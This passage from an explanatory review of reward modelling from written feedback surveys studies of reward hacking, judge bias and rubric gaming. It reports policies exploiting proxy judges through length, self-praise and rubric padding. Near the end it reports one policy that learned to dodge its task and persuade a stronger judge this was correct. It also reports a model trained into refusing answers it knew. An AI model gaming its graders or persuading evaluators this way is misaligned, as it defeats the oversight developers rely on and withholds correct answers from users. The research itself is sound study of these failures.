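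Their experiments with parts of the method removed help to explain the gain. When the bonus was removed but the revised attempts were kept, the averages fell to 66.9% for Qwen3-4B and 68.2% for Gemma3-12B. They fell further, to 66.2% and 66.7%, when the list writer stopped learning after its initial training on human critiques. For Qwen, that is about the same as training on choices alone, and for Gemma it is worse. The lists became useful only after the list writer had also trained on the reward model's own critiques.

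Training a model to copy the human critiques and choices was not enough either. Qwen3-4B fell from 62.9% before training to 61.4%, while Gemma3-12B rose from 63.1% to 65.2%. Both scored well below the models trained on choices with reinforcement learning.

Generative reward models don't always beat conventional ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the best conventional model with eight billion parameters averaged 68.7%, while RM-NLHF with seven billion averaged 63.4%. RM-NLHF with 32 billion parameters reached 73.0%, compared with 71.8% for a conventional model with 70 billion. GPT-5 scored 74.6% with no special training. These models differ in their training data as well as their type, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing critiques.

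Using critiques also makes training slower. A training step with the seven-billion-parameter model took 196 seconds for RM-NLHF, compared with 156 seconds for training on choices alone. After training, both methods run without the auxiliary models.

### Agreement with a critic is not correctness

RM-NLHF assumes that a critique similar to the human one is a good critique. To test this, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 generated critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini's F1 score matched these labels in 42 cases, or 86%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 73% to 93%. They also used the same 49 cases to compare several scoring methods, which tends to overstate the accuracy of the method selected.

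Seeing the human critique helps the judge decide whether another critique is correct. Without it, GPT-5 mini agreed with the labels in only 49% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them in 73% of cases without the human critique and 92% with it.

Gemini was also the judge that produced the wrong-reason rates, including its own. Its 92% accuracy corresponds to four errors in 49 cases. If it errs equally often in both directions, its measured rate of 26% would mean a true rate of about 21%. The problem is probably real, but the published rates have more decimal places than the measurement supports.

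A more basic difficulty is that a critique is one person's opinion of the answers. If the critic overlooks an error that the reward model finds, the model loses its bonus even though it is right. Two people can also prefer the same answer for different good reasons. In the example about the French Revolution, a historian might call the explanation about Louis XVI incomplete rather than inaccurate, and might well agree that the other answer has the better structure. The experiments on choice blindness also found that people can explain choices they never made, so even a fluent critique may not describe why the critic chose that answer.

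Wang and colleagues acknowledge that HelpSteer3's critiques may not transfer to groups with different preferences. This matters more for personal values than for facts. In the orchard example, a reward model that had learned one person's reasons for calling an agent respectful could produce confident but wrong reasons on behalf of another person.

Li and colleagues likewise note that their F1 measures quality only relative to the key points and the checker's labels. The result also depends on how finely the judge divides a critique. With Gemma3-12B, 17% of EnGRICH's correct choices still had critiques that failed the core-argument test, down from 26% without the bonus. When GPT-5.5 split the critiques into single claims and matched them one by one, average agreement with the human critiques was 19%, up from 15%. Both measures improved, but the model's reasons appear much closer to a person's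 on the first than on the second.

The best evidence that RM-NLHF produces better critiques comes from a test that doesn't compare them with human ones. Wang and colleagues gave critiques to Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it to change an answer only as the critique required. On 164 programming problems, 87.2% of programs worked after revision with RM-NLHF's critiques, against 82.3% with critiques from a model trained on choices alone, a difference of eight problems. The gains were smaller on mathematics (68.4% against 67.0%) and general questions (7.0% against 6.6%). Gemini is a strong enough editor that it may also have fixed errors no critique mentioned, despite the instructions, but it had the same opportunity with both sets of critiques.

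### Learning from comments without a reward

Some methods don't use a score. In Scheurer and colleagues' Imitation Learning from Language Feedback, a language model rewrites an answer in response to a person's comment. The system selects a rewrite that follows the comment well, and the policy learns to produce such answers. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes feedback-conditional training, in which the policy learns what kinds of answers receive what kinds of comments. A user can then put a favourable comment, such as "correct and easy to follow", into the prompt and get an answer that would fit it. Neither method has to reduce a mixed comment to one number, and neither has a reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. But without a score, developers can't rank thousands of new answers or train the policy on how much better one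 is than another. Imitation also depends on the quality of the rewrites, and feedback-conditional training depends on whether the policy has learned what the favourable comment means for questions that nobody has commented on.

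## What happens when a policy is trained against the reward

The reported accuracies for IRDA, RM-NLHF and EnGRICH were measured on fixed sets of cases. During training, the cases change as the policy changes, so the reward model soon has to evaluate behaviour that no test covered.

### Why a good test result can mislead

Suppose a reward model judges short stories well, except for one odd kind that it gives 90 points and an expert would give 20. The policy writes such a story once in 1,000 attempts. A test on 200 random stories then has an 82% chance of missing the problem. But in Ye and Benton's experiments with short stories, the policy wrote 64 stories per training step, eight for each of eight prompts, so an odd one would turn up about every 16 steps. If the other seven stories for that prompt get 50 points each, the odd one has an advantage of +35. The update makes such stories more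 likely, so more of them appear and earn high rewards in later steps.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this process with conventional reward models. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, a large "gold" reward model took the place of people in labelling answers. Smaller proxy models were trained on those labels, and policies were then trained against the proxies. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. Larger policies did better overall but over-optimized about as much as smaller ones.

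Policies can also learn to exploit language models that act as judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a larger one. On fixed examples, a judge with 14 billion parameters scored 88 for agreement with the larger judge, or 90 with a rubric in its prompt, where 100 is complete agreement. Yet policies trained against the small judges earned nearly perfect scores from them while the larger judge's scores fell. Bigger judges delayed the fall, but a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the most common safeguard, did not prevent it.

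*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports that a judge's accuracy on fixed examples did not predict whether training would exploit a given flaw, but a measure that included the starting policy's habits did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, accuracy scored 0.379 and the second measure scored 0.974.

### Stopping to ask the expert again

Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training so that the reward model could keep up with the policy. Ye and Benton's protocol does the same with comments:

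1. An expert comments on a sample of the policy's answers and scores them, and the researchers build a proxy reward model from these assessments.
2. The policy trains against the proxy.
3. Training stops at the point of over-optimization.
4. The expert assesses a fresh sample of what the policy now writes, the researchers update the proxy, and the policy resumes training.

In the experiments, the researchers updated the proxy after a fixed number of steps instead of waiting for signs of over-optimization. They report that the interval mattered little within reasonable limits.

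The protocol was tested on two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 assessed them. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from Anthropic, read proposals for research on AI alignment, which is the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. For each proposal, it wrote a plan of about 1,000 words for the best first experiment that one full-time researcher could complete in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 assessed the plans on a scale where 50 represented the work of a median researcher in the field. In both tasks, the "expert" was a stronger language model, not a human.

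The percentages below give each method's gain as a share of the gain from training on the expert's own scores throughout. The savings are relative to the number of expert assessments that such training would require.

| Proxy reward model | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Without expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback in the prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
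| Fine-tuned on full comments | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Feedback in the prompt helped a lot for stories but not at all for plans, since the proxy for plans already recovered 39% without any feedback. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may need less explicit guidance on how to assign scores. Prompts with complete example assessments gave weak results, and rewriting the rubric from fresh assessments stopped helping after the first round. Once the policy had learned to satisfy a prompt that worked at the start, the prompt was hard to fix.

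Fine-tuning worked much better but needed far more feedback. For stories, the version that needed the least feedback used 3,000 assessments at the start and 1,500 more in each later round. Fine-tuning on only a few examples reduced the proxy's agreement with the expert, so Ye and Benton recommend a large first batch. If a human expert took ten minutes per story, the first 3,000 assessments would take 500 hours. A company could pay for that, but nobody will spend that long explaining what they mean by a word like "respect".

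### Comments against scores

Ye and Benton also tested how much of the benefit came from the experts' written comments. In one version, the proxy was given an expert's comment on a story, but not the expert's score, and wrote its own assessment. They removed assessments that mentioned the comment, then trained the proxy to write the remaining ones without being given the comment. This proxy recovered about 80% of the gain, the same as a proxy that also had access to the expert's scores and the reasoning behind them. Experts who dislike scoring stories could apparently provide only comments.

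The reverse experiment kept the scores and discarded the comments. A conventional reward model learned to predict the expert's scores directly from as many assessments as the largest version with comments, which began with 20,000. The policy over-optimized against this model within 200 steps in every round. Each update to the reward model restored its agreement with the expert on the policy's current stories, but the agreement soon collapsed again. The proxy trained on full comments was much more robust, with 800 steps between updates.

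This is direct evidence that training on written comments can make a reward harder to exploit. However, the proxy trained on comments also wrote a critique before each score, while the conventional model gave its score immediately, so some of the robustness may come from the extra computation at each judgment. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and results varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random seed.

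Another test shows why the fresh comments mattered. The researchers trained a new policy from scratch against each of the proxies from three successive rounds. All three proxies agreed with the expert about equally well near the start of training, but after several hundred steps the later two agreed much better than the first. The second and third proxies recovered the whole gain, while the first, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, did not. All three would have scored equally well on a test that used only the untrained policy's stories.

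### Advantage correlation

To follow a proxy's quality during training, Ye and Benton use the advantage correlation. It measures whether the proxy and the expert agree on which answers to the same prompt are better than average:

ρ = average of (expert's advantage × proxy's advantage) / (SD of expert's advantages × SD of proxy's advantages)

SD is the standard deviation. They calculate ρ for each prompt and average it over many prompts. Suppose the policy writes four stories for one prompt:

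| Story | Expert's score | Expert's advantage | Proxy's score | Proxy's advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | −5 | 65 | −2 | 10 |
| 2 | 70 | +5 | 72 | +5 | 25 |
| 3 | 80 | +15 | 71 | +4 | 60 |
| 4 | 50 | −15 | 60 | −7 | 105 |
| **Average** | **65** | **0** | **67** | **0** | **50** |

The standard deviations are 11.2 and 4.8, so ρ is 50 / (11.2 × 4.8), which is 0.92 when calculated from the unrounded values. The proxy's scores are two points higher on average and much closer together, but neither difference affects the correlation. Even with a correlation of 0.92, the proxy scores the second story higher than the third, which the expert liked best.

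If a training step changed each story's probability in proportion to its advantage and changed nothing else, the expert's average score would move in proportion to the average product, which is positive here, so the policy would improve. But one update to a neural network changes the probability of many stories at once, including some that are not in the sample. Ye and Benton's estimates predicted progress at almost every point, even while the expert's scores were falling. They suspect this is because incoherence, invented facts or excessive length can make a score collapse suddenly, while improvements come slowly.

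A high average correlation can also miss rare answers that the proxy overrates. Suppose the policy adds a fifth story that gets 20 points from the expert and 90 from the proxy. The correlation for this prompt falls from 0.92 to −0.60. But if this happens for one prompt in 100 and the others stay at 0.92, the average is still 0.90. The policy will learn from the exception because the fifth story's advantage is so large.

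The measure also requires many expert assessments. If two sets of scores were completely unrelated, the correlation for a single prompt with four stories would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.58. Averaging over ten prompts reduces this to 0.18, and averaging over 250 prompts reduces it to 0.04. Using 250 prompts takes 1,000 expert assessments, roughly the number Ye and Benton needed for a clear measurement. Repeating such a measurement every 100 steps would soon take as many assessments as the proxy was meant to save.

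The correlation is still useful for choosing between proxies. Ye and Benton advise taking the proxy with the higher correlation when the proxies are built in similar ways. They also found that the correlation tends to fall faster when a proxy is easier to over-optimize against.

### Noise the policy cannot use and bias it can

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

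score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is the part of a score that changes when the same judge grades the same answer again. Suppose repeated gradings of a story have a standard deviation of 8 points, and one story is truly 5 points better than another. The better story gets the higher score only 67% of the time. Averaging four gradings of each story raises this to 81% but quadruples the grading work. Noise slows training, but a policy can't learn to exploit it because it follows no pattern in the answers.

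The wording of the judge's prompt is another source of error, as the differences between Ye's and Benton's prompts showed. Across many prompts, this variation looks like noise. But a training run usually uses one prompt throughout, so that prompt's peculiarities bias every step in the same way, and the policy can adapt to them.

A policy can exploit a bias only if it controls the feature that triggers it. A judge that compares two answers may favour the one it reads first, but the policy does not choose the order, and asking the judge twice with the answers swapped can cancel most of this position bias. A bias towards long answers is more dangerous because any policy can write more. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with a grader that rewarded long answers, and the habit of writing them spread to new questions in all eight runs.

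Wang and colleagues added known biases to an ordinary judge to see how quickly a policy would exploit them. A second judge checked each answer for one feature, such as particular words or praise of the answer itself, and the system added a bonus of 0.5 if the feature was present. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation began sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature. On a dataset of tasks with detailed instructions, it began at step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful ones.

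A policy that exploits a bias in the reward can end up worse than it was before training. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

A judge can also be biased on a particular topic. Yue and Vance taught language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a reward of 1 for an answer that the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". A strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. When tested on new questions after training, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. It still knew most of them, and named 94% of the refused capitals correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

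The grader's verdicts on those twelve answers caused this. When the grader was otherwise as lenient as an answer key, the model refused 5% of the questions about capitals if the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% if it rejected them all. By contrast, when a judge rewarded a single incorrect answer, the model mostly memorized that answer for that one question.

A false feature that a person has confirmed is the more harmful kind of error. If the prompt in an orchard system wrongly says that a respectful agent never leaves its orchard, the reward model will penalize every agent that leaves, and the policy can easily learn this pattern. One careless confirmation might do more damage than several careless labels on unrelated trajectories, although nobody has tested this with confirmed features.

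### Two ways to game a rubric

A rubric makes the reward easier to inspect, but a policy can still exploit it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models checked the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

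Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose an answer newly earns credit for three criteria with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the whole panel rejects the second. The rate is 0.7 / 2.0, or 35%. During training with the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones.

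GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B over the course of training. The difference between them had looked modest before training, when GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on medical criteria 83% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 92%. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

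Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of the wrong credits, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In the acidosis example, a judge might give credit for "recommends about 150 mEq over four hours" to an answer that states the dose but not the period. In 35%, the judge filled in something the answer had not said. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. Splitting compound criteria into separate checks should help with the first kind, though it means running more checks.

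A stronger judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Judges given the rubric preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge over the original model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges of the same quality without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

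The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a format. Less than 9% depended on whether a claim was true or a fault was absent. Adding material was the easiest way to raise the score, and answers became much longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they did not train another policy with more criteria against false or irrelevant content.

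People's comments might supply some of the missing criteria. People readily complain about answers that are too long or irrelevant, whereas a language model that writes a rubric from a reference answer mostly lists what that answer contains. But people can complain only about faults they have seen, so they would need to comment on answers that the policy writes during training.

### Defences

A common idea is to use several judges, in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* made the early case for this with conventional reward models. If five judges each made mistakes independently in 10% of cases, their majority would be wrong in only 0.9%. However, language models trained on similar text don't make independent mistakes. In Yue and Vance's experiments with four judges from four laboratories, when one judge rejected a correct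 answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. Training on the majority verdict of five judges did not help, since the two resulting models still refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw the same limit in school mathematics. Their reward was the probability that a language model judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward continued to rise. Averaging over four judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

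Giving the judge the correct answers to 10% of the training problems kept accuracy stable, and giving it 1% led to only a slight decline. For a question such as whether an agent is respectful, the nearest equivalent would be a person's judgments on a small random sample of new trajectories. It is unknown whether 1% would be enough in that case, because a person's labels are not certain in the way mathematical answers are.

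*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step, the same part for all answers to a prompt. In the acidosis example, answer B had the wrong dose but beat answer A by 0.81 to 0.64 because of its explanations. If it drops the criteria on partial correction, the base deficit and the pitfall, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.71. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore no longer earns a reward at every step.

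GPT-4o-mini was the judge during Qwen3-8B's training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, checked the results. On medical questions without dropout, GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%, while Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The table gives Sonnet's scores.

| | Medical: peak | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
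|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout adds almost no overhead, but it only slows the decline. On scientific questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Dropout also can't repair a rubric that favours the wrong answer overall, because B would still lead on average over many random draws.

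Developers can also rewrite the rubric as the policy changes. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a system for writing research reports, argues that fixed rubrics fail because they don't adapt to new behaviour. The system therefore adds negative rules when new ways of gaming the reward appear during training, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such rules respond only to behaviour the policy has already produced. It instead simulates a policy that games the rubric before training begins and repairs the weaknesses it finds. Ye and Benton's rubrics stopped improving after one update, which suggests that rewriting alone may have limited benefits.

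If none of this prevents over-optimization, developers can at least stop training in time. The training judge's score can't show when to stop, because it was highest at or near the end in all of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. The researchers propose a signal that needs no judge during training. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the system measures how much less probable the same answers are without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns the rubric's standards. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, and in every run it was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. However, the signal can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

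### When the reference judge is fooled too

Nearly all these experiments measure true quality with a stronger language model, which may have weaknesses of its own. Liu and colleagues trained judges to reason at length before giving a score, in imitation of the larger judge they used to measure true quality. Policies trained against these judges kept improving according to the larger judge, but one had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that this was the right response. It did so in all of the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected, and explicit warnings in the larger judge's prompt did not stop it from scoring these answers highly. The policy also ranked near the top of a public creative-writing benchmark that used a different judge.

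Ye and Benton's results depend on a language model in the same way. Claude Opus both supplied the feedback and measured the gain, so a policy that learned to produce whatever Claude Opus rates highly would count as a success. A human expert would miss different errors and probably grade less consistently. Reading a few dozen of the trained policy's answers takes an hour or two, and for Liu and colleagues it revealed what two strong judges had missed.
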